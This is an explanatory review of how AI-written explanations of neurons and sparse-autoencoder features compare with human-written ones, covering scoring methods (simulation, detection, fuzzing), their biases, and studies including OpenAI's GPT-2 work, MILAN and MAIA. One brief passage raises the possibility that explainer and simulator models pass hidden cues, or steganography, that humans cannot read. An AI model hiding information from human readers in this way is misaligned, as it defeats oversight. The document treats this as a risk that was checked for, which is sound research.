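# Automated and human-written explanations of neural network components: how they compare

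## What is a neuron explanation, and how is it scored?

A neuron explanation is a short phrase in ordinary language that describes what makes one small part of a neural network respond, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". For a long time, researchers wrote these phrases by hand. Since 2022, several groups have had AI systems write them and compared the results with human-written ones. Some report that the AI explanations were as good as the human ones or better. Judging those reports requires knowing what the phrases describe and how their quality is scored.

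### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that transforms each token separately. The neuron outputs a single number for each token, called its activation, and Feldhus and Kopf count the neuron as active when that number is positive. Image models also have neurons, with an activation for each image.

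Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of neurons, but a single neuron then takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these concepts. It is a second, small network that learns to reproduce the first network's internal state through a very wide middle layer, in which only a few units may be non-zero at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) set out to label the units of SAEs in which fewer than 60 units were non-zero at once. One of these SAEs had 131,000 units. Each unit in the middle layer is called an SAE feature and corresponds to a direction in the original network's internal state. A feature,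 like a neuron, has an activation on every token, so the same procedures can be used to describe and score both.

OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the best-known early project, gives a safety reason for wanting these descriptions. It may be hard to tell from a model's outputs alone whether the model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and looking inside could provide the missing information. Learning what the individual components do is a simple place to start. Descriptions also have more everyday uses. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, so that users could search and steer the model's internal state in plain language.

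Large models have too many neurons for people to explain by hand. OpenAI's project covered 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. At five minutes a neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or nearly thirteen years of full-time work. A single SAE can have even more features than GPT-2 has neurons. Paulo and colleagues estimate that having Llama 3.1 70b describe a million features costs about $200.

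### From exemplars to a simulation score

The usual automated procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the full paper behind OpenAI's announcement. The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe its steps.

The method begins with exemplars, the texts on which the neuron is highly active. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that produced the strongest activations. A second model, the explainer (here GPT-4), receives the exemplars with the activation of each token and writes a description. A third model, the simulator, receives the description and a text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. If the description is good, the predictions should rise and fall with the real values.

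Later pipelines differ in the details. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each, with delimiters around the active tokens and their activation strengths listed after the passage. They take exemplars from the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest alone lead to concise, specific descriptions that miss the weaker ones. With the wider sample, however, the explainer sometimes writes a description so general that it hardly means anything.

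The texts used for scoring should differ from the exemplars, or the explainer could score well by describing what it had already been given. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran delphi, a widely used open-source library for this work, and found that the explainer had also received 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature, because the code drew both sets with the same random seed.

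The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations and the predicted ones. Write $a_i$ for the real activation on token $i$ and $p_i$ for the prediction, with $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$ for their averages. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(p_i - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}}$$

Chen notes that OpenAI's released code computes the sums over all tokens from all test texts, pooled. The score is 1 when predictions and activations lie on a rising straight line, about 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when they move in opposite directions. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each doesn't change the score, so the simulator needs to match only the pattern of activations, not their absolute size.

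EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that wrote one of the main open-source pipelines, discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose we test two descriptions of this feature on six tokens from different passages. The narrow description is "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" and the broad one is "the word 'stop'". The numbers in this example are invented.

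| Token | Real activation | Prediction from narrow description | Prediction from broad description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "music" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "don't stop" | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| "stop" in "won't stop" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "stop" in "stop sign" | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The real activations average 3, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 110. For the narrow description, the squared deviations of the predictions add up to 83.3 and the products in the numerator add up to 50, so the score is 50/√(110 × 83.3), or about 0.52. For the broad description, these sums are 99.3 and 62, so the score is about 0.59. The broad description scores higher even though it wrongly predicts activation on the bus stop and the stop sign and omits the one thing that distinguishes this feature from other "stop" detectors.

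### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is active in a piece of text. Such a classifier can have low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of the tokens picked out by the description on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the active tokens that the description picks out. In the example, the narrow description has perfect precision because the one token it picks out is correct, but its recall is one half because it misses one of the two active tokens. The broad description picks out four tokens, including both active ones, so it has perfect recall and a precision of one half.

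Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make the same point with an imagined image neuron that is active on pets. The test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" gets perfect recall, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is 0.5. "Dog" gets perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. In a popular kind of human evaluation, raters look at the most activating images and decide whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

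EleutherAI argues that simulation also favors broad descriptions. Given one, the simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still reach a high correlation. The six-token example supports this, but the result depends heavily on which tokens are in the test. The ranking can reverse if the test gains six more tokens, made up of three uses of "stop" on which the feature doesn't activate ("full stop", "a stop in Paris", "stop the car") and three unrelated words. If the simulator predicts 8 for each new "stop" under the broad description and 0 under the narrow one, the broad score falls to 0.46 and the narrow score rises to 0.58.

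So the problem is more the choice of test texts than the formula. Most features activate on very little text, so a random sample might contain no activations. Researchers therefore usually score on a "top-and-random" mix of strongly activating texts and random ones. Paulo and colleagues say this reduces noise with little compute but acknowledge that it introduces bias. Near misses such as "bus stop" are rare in the mix, so they barely lower the score of a description that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues removed correct labels at random or added superfluous ones to test whether scores on 18 metrics would drop as they should. Pearson correlation and four other metrics passed, but evaluation on top-and-random samples failed.

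### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. EleutherAI proposed two tests that require only yes-or-no answers.

In detection, a scoring model is given the description and a few whole passages, and must pick out the passages that activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. Detection is a less strict test than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to identify the exact word that activates the feature.

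Fuzzing brings the word back in. Some tokens in each passage carry highlights, and the scorer has to decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones the description is about. In EleutherAI's first version the wrong highlights fell on inactive tokens within activating passages. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their descriptions and scores, instead highlights random tokens in passages where the feature is silent. The site's page on the method, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, gives the formula:

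$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the number of passages in which the feature is active, and $TP$ is the number of those that the scorer accepts. $N$ is the number of passages in which the feature is inactive, and $TN$ is the number of those that the scorer rejects. Neuronpedia uses 100 of each. A scorer that accepts 80 of the active passages and rejects 70 of the inactive ones gets 0.75. A scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.5, as does one that guesses at random. Applied to the six tokens in the table instead of to passages, the same formula gives both the narrow and the broad description 0.75, so the broad one no longer has an advantage.

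Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70b would cost $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection. Simulation would cost $3,600 with access to token probabilities, which the providers of leading closed models do not give out, and $18,700 without it. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, so the scores are related but not interchangeable.

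The cheaper tests probably don't fix the bias towards broad descriptions. EleutherAI acknowledged that these tests share it, because randomly chosen counterexamples are a weak test of precision. A random passage will seldom contain "bus stop", so a scorer using the broad description will seldom make the mistake that would show the description is too broad. EleutherAI suggested taking counterexamples from closely related features, but left most of that work for later.

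Another weakness of fuzzing is that many items can be answered correctly without the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating passages had been cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is highlighted scores 0.979 on these items, while the language models given the description averaged 0.838. The stored runs do not record which tokens were highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the code. Under a more cautious assumption about the wrong highlights, the rule scores 0.880 and its lead is no longer statistically clear. There is also little sign that the language models exploited the position of the highlight. Even so, a score of 0.84 on such a test means little without the score of a rule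 that ignores the description for comparison.

### Setting people against machines

Every comparison of human and machine descriptions needs a human baseline, a set of descriptions written by people for the machine to match. These can come from a contractor paid by the hour or a researcher who has studied the network for months, and a machine that beats the contractor may still lose to the researcher. Machine explainers vary just as much. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, whereas Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to write these descriptions.

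Explainers also differ in the material they are given. Bills and colleagues used 20 exemplars per neuron, and Paulo and colleagues used 40 per feature. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* explainer gets 24 tokens around each peak of activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The random choice of examples also affects scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the activating examples at random and scored the same features again. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. If a person and a machine work from different exemplars, part of any gap between their scores may be due to chance.

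The number of attempts allowed can skew a comparison between human and machine explanations. Some pipelines generate k descriptions of a neuron, score them all and keep the best, a practice known as best-of-k. If the scores of a writer's descriptions of one neuron are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten will score about 0.15 above that writer's average, with no gain in insight. A machine that gets ten attempts has that advantage over a person who gets one. Choosing the best description on one set of texts and reporting its score on another reduces the advantage, because part of the winning margin was noise.

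Automated explainers also have the advantage that they can get a lot of feedback. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measuring the neuron's activations on them and having GPT-4 revise the description. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system built around this kind of loop, in which one component keeps revising the description as new activation data come in. A person who writes a description once and never learns its score is doing a different task. When EleutherAI scored human descriptions, it cautioned that people do not always write them to get high fuzzing and detection scores.

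Finally, the score depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues got higher simulation scores on average from Claude Sonnet 3.5 than from Llama 70b. The wording of a description can also affect its score, especially in fuzzing. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, simulation scores mostly kept the features in the same order, with a reliability of 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For fuzzing, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. On a test that sensitive to wording, a writer who is good at phrasing descriptions could outscore one who understands the feature better.

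Paulo and colleagues also had human raters grade, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted the passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with the human grades (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But these raters, like the automated scorers, were comparing a description with the texts on which a feature is active. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of the sentences, and "active on full stops" would score equally well in both cases. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore also tested whether neurons had the causal effects that their GPT-4 descriptions implied. They found little sign of these effects, even for the descriptions with the highest confidence.

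## Did GPT-4 explain GPT-2 neurons as well as paid humans?

GPT-4 did worse than paid humans in the first large comparison of this kind on a language model, which OpenAI published in May 2023. GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, and contractors wrote descriptions to serve as a human baseline. OpenAI wrote that "even GPT‑4 gives worse explanations than humans" and concluded that there was room for improvement. According to OpenAI, two members of the team, Nick Cammarata and William Saunders, had set up earlier human baselines from descriptions by researchers.

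GPT-4 explained each neuron from only a few text excerpts. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who used OpenAI's released code, report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that each prompt contained five 64-token excerpts, chosen from 60,000 because they produced the neuron's highest activations. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), who reused OpenAI's activation data, also give the number as five in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. The 20 texts mentioned in Atkinson and Feucht's class notes are probably the ones OpenAI stored for each neuron, not the ones GPT-4 saw. Pichat and colleagues add that using more excerpts barely raised the explanations' scores, and that using excerpts with weaker activations lowered them.

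The contractors outscored GPT-4, but Pichat and colleagues report that both sets of descriptions scored low, with GPT-4's averaging a simulation score of only 0.15. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had a GPT-4 description that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting, and also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 couldn't explain. The contractors' higher scores therefore don't mean that they could say what a typical GPT-2 neuron does.

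The explanations probably scored low largely because the neurons themselves were hard to describe. OpenAI also tried describing other directions in the model's internal state, using a procedure that Atkinson and Feucht lay out. It starts from a random direction, has GPT-4 describe it, adjusts the direction so that its activations correlate better with the simulator's predictions, and then repeats the description and adjustment. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The procedure tuned the directions to get high scores, so this isn't a fair test of GPT-4's skill, but the same method of writing descriptions did far better on directions that were easier to describe.

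The result also depends on when the study was done and which two models it used. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores rose slowly as the explainer model got larger and fell sharply as the subject model, whose neurons are being explained, got larger. In 2024, Choi and colleagues used an explainer trained for the task and reported a far better result for automated explanations of Llama neurons.

### People as judges

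OpenAI's contractors also evaluated descriptions, partly because of a worry about what Atkinson and Feucht call steganography, or hidden writing. The explainer and the simulator are both language models, so a description might contain cues that help the simulator predict activations but mean nothing to a human reader. The simulation score can't detect this because it is computed without human readers. OpenAI therefore checked whether people preferred higher-scoring descriptions, and they did.

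That makes hidden cues unlikely as a general explanation of the high scores. The preferred descriptions may still be wrong, since human raters can easily accept one that is too broad, like "animal" for the pet neuron.

The human evaluations also exposed a weakness in the automated judge. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators improved with size but still performed worse than humans. Some of the low scores may therefore come from the simulator's failure to apply a good description. If people write more conditions into their descriptions than GPT-4 does ("only when negated", "only at the start of a text"), a weak simulator would fail to use more of what they wrote, and the real human lead would be larger than the measured one. If GPT-4's phrasing is harder to apply, the measured lead would be too large.

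OpenAI had one more check on the score, with no people in it. In ablation scoring, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and let GPT-2 carry on, to see how much its predictions of the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

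Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens. The result is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the neuron's average value. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. Both measures evaluate the simulated activations, and neither compares the wording of a description with a known right answer.

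### Puzzles with a known answer

Real neurons have no known correct explanation to check against. When GPT-4 and a contractor disagree, the score can show whose explanation better predicts activations on the test texts, but both may be wrong. OpenAI avoided this problem with "neuron puzzles", which are made-up activation patterns. Researchers built each one by hand to follow a rule they had chosen, so anyone can compare a description with the rule. OpenAI credits Saunders with the idea, Henk Tillman with the puzzles and Rajan Troll with the human baseline for them.

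One puzzle resembles the "don't stop" feature from the six-token example. The invented neuron is active on language about stopping or preventing something, but only when the sentence negates it. The web page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows that GPT-4, given OpenAI's original prompt, described the neuron as "verbs related to cessation or stopping". This is clearly wrong because it omits the negation, though simulation could still give it a good score, as it did the broad "stop" description.

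So the puzzles can catch overly broad descriptions that simulation misses. An explainer may do badly on a real neuron because the neuron has no short description, but every puzzle has one, so failure on a puzzle points to the explainer.

Real GPT-2 neurons seldom follow one tidy rule as the puzzles do, so an explainer that solves the puzzles well might still do badly on real neurons. The set is also small, with 19 puzzles in the version that Lee and colleagues used, and Troll is only one person. *FIND* (2023), a later benchmark, applies the same idea to more than 2,000 generated functions whose structure is known in advance. Some work on numbers, others on strings of text, and some are small neural modules that respond to a chosen concept. The benchmark also combines functions and adds bias and noise, which makes them less tidy than a hand-built puzzle.

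### The same model with a different prompt

Lee and colleagues asked how much of GPT-4's performance came from the way OpenAI had laid out the evidence. The original prompt put each token on its own line, followed by its activation. This took about four times as many tokens as the text alone, and a person would struggle to read it.

Lee and colleagues wrote four replacement prompts. "Summary" showed the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. "Highlight" put square brackets around those tokens in the text. The third did both, and the fourth also added the activation values. The average prompt shrank from 2,338 tokens to between 886 and 1,360.

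They tried all five layouts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. For the simulation scores, they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI didn't release the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. For the human ratings, five authors graded descriptions from 1 to 5 while looking at the neuron's activations, without knowing which layout had produced each description. The results for the original layout and for Summary, the best overall of the other four, were as follows.

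| Explainer and layout | Simulation score, random neurons | Simulation score, more interpretable neurons | Human rating, more interpretable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5, Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4, Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

The "more interpretable" neurons are a random sample of those with a published OpenAI score above 0.35. This choice slightly favors GPT-4 with the original layout, because the published scores came from that combination.

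The prompt's layout mattered a great deal for GPT-3.5. For example, one neuron in layer 36 responds to the word "to". With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 described it as "words related to financial markets and economic conditions", which raters scored 1.4. With the Summary prompt, it named the preposition "to", which raters scored 4.8. For GPT-4, no layout was significantly better than another in either the simulation scores or the ratings.

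The prompt's layout probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4 and the contractors. GPT-4 could work with the original, hard-to-read format, and four more readable ones gave it no reliable advantage. But Lee and colleagues changed only the layout. They didn't give GPT-4 more texts or let it test a guess on new ones, and they had no human-written descriptions for comparison. Their simulator was also weaker than OpenAI's, so it may have missed some improvements.

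The GPT-3.5 rows show, though, that the choice of prompt can distort a comparison between explainers. With OpenAI's prompt, the human raters put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-3.5 by 0.88 points. With the Summary prompt, the lead was 0.09. Most of the difference under OpenAI's prompt therefore came from GPT-3.5's trouble with the format, although the comparison is rough because the raters judged the two models in separate rounds. The prompt can distort comparisons between people and models in the same way. OpenAI's finding that scores rise with the explainer's capability may also partly reflect which models can read a long column of numbers.

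The table also shows that on the more interpretable neurons, with the original layout, GPT-4's simulation score is slightly lower than GPT-3.5's, even though the raters much preferred GPT-4's descriptions. The small difference in scores means little because the two samples of neurons differed. But the scores don't reflect an improvement that was obvious to five people looking at the activations. If Lee and colleagues had relied on simulation alone, they would have seen no reason to pay for GPT-4.

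On the puzzles, the layout made some difference even to GPT-4. It wrote three descriptions of each puzzle per layout. These are the three puzzles shown on the web page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, with one description from each layout and the number of correct answers:

| Invented rule | GPT-4, original layout | GPT-4, Summary |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual word replaces the key word of a common idiom | "synonyms or substitutions for words typically used in idioms or common phrases" (3 of 3) | "synonyms or alternative words often used to replace more common words…" (3 of 3) |
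| Years that are historically wrong | "numerical representations of specific years in historical events" (0 of 3) | "incorrect historical dates" (3 of 3) |
| Stopping or preventing, only when negated | "verbs related to cessation or stopping" (0 of 3) | "negative sentences using the verb 'stop' in the future or present tense" (3 of 3) |

In both failures, GPT-4 identified the topic but missed the condition. These examples were chosen for illustration, and the difference across all 19 puzzles was less pronounced. Lee and colleagues used a model that turns sentences into vectors to measure how close each description was in meaning to the true rule. GPT-4's average similarity rose from 0.856 with the original layout to 0.866 with Summary, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These scores are not percentages of correct answers.

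OpenAI's format didn't last in any case. The delimiters that EleutherAI adopted in its place work much like Highlight.

Lee and colleagues rated the descriptions themselves because they thought the work needed more attention and expertise than crowdworkers could be expected to bring. If judging a description is that hard, writing one is probably no easier, so specialists might have beaten GPT-4 by more than OpenAI's contractors did in 2023.

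### Neuronpedia's guessing game

Neuronpedia, now a site for SAE features, began in 2023 as a game in which anyone could try to explain neurons better than GPT. It showed players a neuron from GPT-2 small and the texts that activated it most. Players could vote for an existing explanation, often written by GPT, or submit their own and have it scored automatically. Each score cost about $0.24, so players had a limited number of attempts per day.

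Some players on Neuronpedia thought the scorer was wrong. In the comments, one mentioned "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another complained that the correct answer had ranked very low. A third thought the top description had won by overgeneralizing. This fits OpenAI's observation that GPT-4's own descriptions tended to be too broad.

These complaints are anecdotal. Players who lost to a machine had a reason to blame the scoring, and nobody counted those who found the scores fair. The players may also have been wrong about the neurons, because they saw mostly the strongest activations. A description that looked too vague to them could have been more accurate on weaker activations. Commenters also called particular neurons a polysemantic mess, and those neurons may have had no correct explanation.

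The game also wasn't a fair contest between people and GPT. Players could read GPT's description first, see a score and try again with different wording, so a win didn't show that they could work out a neuron's behavior from the evidence alone. One winning player said their first answer was slightly better, but it didn't show up as beating GPT, so they submitted another one that did.

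## Did automated descriptions of image neurons match those of human experts?

Researchers at MIT gave eight human experts and MAIA, an AI system from 2024, the same tools for describing neurons in image models, and neither was consistently better. The experts' descriptions predicted what activated the neurons better than MAIA's in two models and worse in a third. For artificial neurons with a known correct description, judges preferred MAIA's answer 53% of the time. An earlier MIT system, MILAN, was instead scored on how closely its descriptions resembled ones people had written.

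### How MILAN chooses a phrase

Earlier automated methods labelled image neurons with words from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that describes neurons in open-ended phrases instead. MILAN works from the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Because an image neuron usually responds to part of an image, each image comes with a mask that shows only the regions where the neuron is most active.

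One option would be to choose the phrase that a person would most probably write about these regions. But Hernandez and colleagues found that many human descriptions were accurate but generic. For example, one neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, responds specifically to text on screens, and the human description was just "text". MILAN therefore looks for the phrase $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplar regions $E$:

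$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions with $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. Subtracting the second term penalizes stock phrases that would fit many neurons. It also penalizes common words such as "the", which makes the results ungrammatical, so MILAN reduces the penalty with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2:

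$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would write "text" for these exemplars with probability 0.10 and for neurons in general with probability 0.05. For "text on screens", the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "text" scores −1.70 and "text on screens" scores −1.61, so the specific phrase ranks higher even though people are half as likely to write it for these exemplars. If that probability were 0.04 instead of 0.05, the specific phrase would score −1.84 and rank lower. This weight therefore favors specific phrases only mildly. MILAN also scores only the 50 candidates found by a search under $p(d \mid E)$, so a phrase that people would hardly ever write is unlikely to be chosen.

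### The annotators

Both probabilities come from models that learned from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues collected these on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, where three workers described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven image models. The workers saw the same 15 masked images that MILAN uses and were told to summarize in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions, which "might all show the same thing" or several different things.

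These workers weren't experts. They needed at least 100 approved tasks and had to pass a short test, in which they picked the best caption for each of two neurons. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it. They couldn't test a guess on another image.

The workers often described the same neuron differently. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". To measure agreement, Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two sentences by their meaning in context. In the main test, they trained MILAN on the descriptions from all the models except one, then compared its output with the human descriptions for the model left out. The models below were trained on either ImageNet, a large set of photographs labelled by object, or Places365, a set of scenes.

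| Held-out model | MILAN and annotators | MILAN without the penalty and annotators | NetDissect and annotators | Annotators with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions matched the annotators' descriptions more closely than the annotators' descriptions matched one another. The two agreement scores may not be strictly comparable, because each neuron has three human descriptions. If MILAN's score counts only the closest of the three, it will be higher than the score for an average pair.

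Even if the figures are comparable, they don't show that MILAN described the neurons better than the annotators did. NetDissect, an older method that gives each neuron a single label from a fixed list, does about as well as a human annotator on this measure. A system trained on thousands of descriptions can also score well by learning the typical phrase for a kind of image, since that phrase will be fairly close to what most people write. MILAN's descriptions are consistent with this explanation, as they averaged 2.7 words against the annotators' 4.5 and used about 1,000 different words against the annotators' 4,600.

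### Agreeing with people and predicting the neuron

Scoring descriptions by their agreement with human ones favors descriptions that resemble what the annotators wrote. If the annotators wrote "text", then "text" gets a perfect score and "text on screens" scores lower, even when it is more accurate. Hernandez and colleagues penalized stock phrases because human descriptions were too generic, then scored the results against human descriptions. The penalty still raised agreement, so being more specific and matching the annotators didn't conflict on average, but the score can't show whether the extra detail was correct.

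Later systems scored higher than MILAN on the same measure. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore of 0.382 for its own system and 0.381 for ClipCap, a captioning model, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. All three were trained on the same workers' descriptions. A gain of 0.02 means that a system's phrases are slightly closer to what those workers wrote. The calculation does not involve the neurons themselves.

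Measuring agreement with human descriptions does catch gross errors. For one neuron, the annotator wrote "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", while MILAN generated "noodle dishes". For another, the human description was "sea life" and MILAN's was "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues called this part of their evaluation a "sanity check" and said it was not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

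An experiment that used MILAN's descriptions to change a model gave better evidence of their quality. Researchers trained an image classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without this misleading text. The researchers used MILAN's descriptions to identify 300 of 1,024 neurons as related to text. Deleting 13 of those neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The descriptions must therefore have contained some correct information about those neurons, even if an annotator would have described them differently. The experiment didn't test human descriptions, so it doesn't show whether a person would have found the same neurons.

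### An agent that runs experiments

MILAN shares the annotators' main limitation, which is that it can only describe the images it is given. If every exemplar shows a man in a suit, the neuron could be responding to the suit, the tie or the chin. Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, to run experiments that distinguish between such possibilities.

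MAIA is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, connected to a set of tools. It writes short Python programs that call the tools, receives the results and writes the next program. The tools can find the 15 ImageNet images that most activate a neuron, generate images from text, edit images and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. MAIA is instructed to list several hypotheses, test all of them and revise the list after each experiment. When it is confident, it writes a short label and a longer description.

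MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes this loop for one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron might be responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties, then generated and edited images to test each possibility separately. In one test it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the activation rose. The face and chin were in both versions, so the tie was the likely cause. The exemplars alone could not have settled this, because they showed ties and chins together.

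MAIA's experiments can still go wrong. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the exemplars had, then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted that one picture. Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. To limit it, they let MAIA get descriptions of the images from a new instance of GPT-4V that has not been given the earlier hypotheses. The image tools also fail at times, especially on unusual requests such as replacing a person with a vase.

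MAIA needs a lot of resources to run all these experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls it impractical for an SAE with thousands of features, though practical once a researcher has narrowed the list to a handful.

### Eight experts with the same tools

Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on three models. ResNet-152 learned to classify labelled photographs, DINO learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with text. MAIA and MILAN described 100 neurons in each model, chosen at random from several layers.

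Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of these neurons, or about 25 per model, with one description per neuron. Shaham and colleagues report that all eight knew Python but don't give their years of experience. The eight researchers received the same instructions as MAIA, wrote programs with the same tools and answered in the same format. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments on a neuron, and up to 39 on the harder ones.

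This comparison is much fairer than the ones on GPT-2 because the people were interpretability specialists who could test their guesses as freely as the automated system could. In the GPT-2 comparisons, OpenAI's contractors were not specialists, and Neuronpedia's players could read GPT's answer before writing their own.

The scoring doesn't use human descriptions as the standard, so a human description can lose. It works as follows:

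1. GPT-4 receives a description and writes seven prompts for images that should strongly activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", these might include a Venetian mask and a red bus.
2. The prompts from MAIA's, MILAN's and the expert's descriptions go into one pool of 42.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 takes each description in turn and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
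4. DALL-E 3, an image generator, turns the prompts into images, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation on them.

A good description should pick out images that strongly activate the neuron without leaving out other kinds of images that also activate it. Because the three descriptions share a pool of prompts, omissions can count against a description. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, dog prompts from a rival description may end up among its "unrelated" images and produce high activations. But if all three descriptions miss the dogs, the pool contains no dogs, and the test can't detect the omission.

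The shared pool can also hide that a description is too broad. Suppose one description of the bow-tie neuron is "formal clothes" and another is "bow ties". Prompts about bow ties fit both, so the broad description gets credit for images that came from the specific one.

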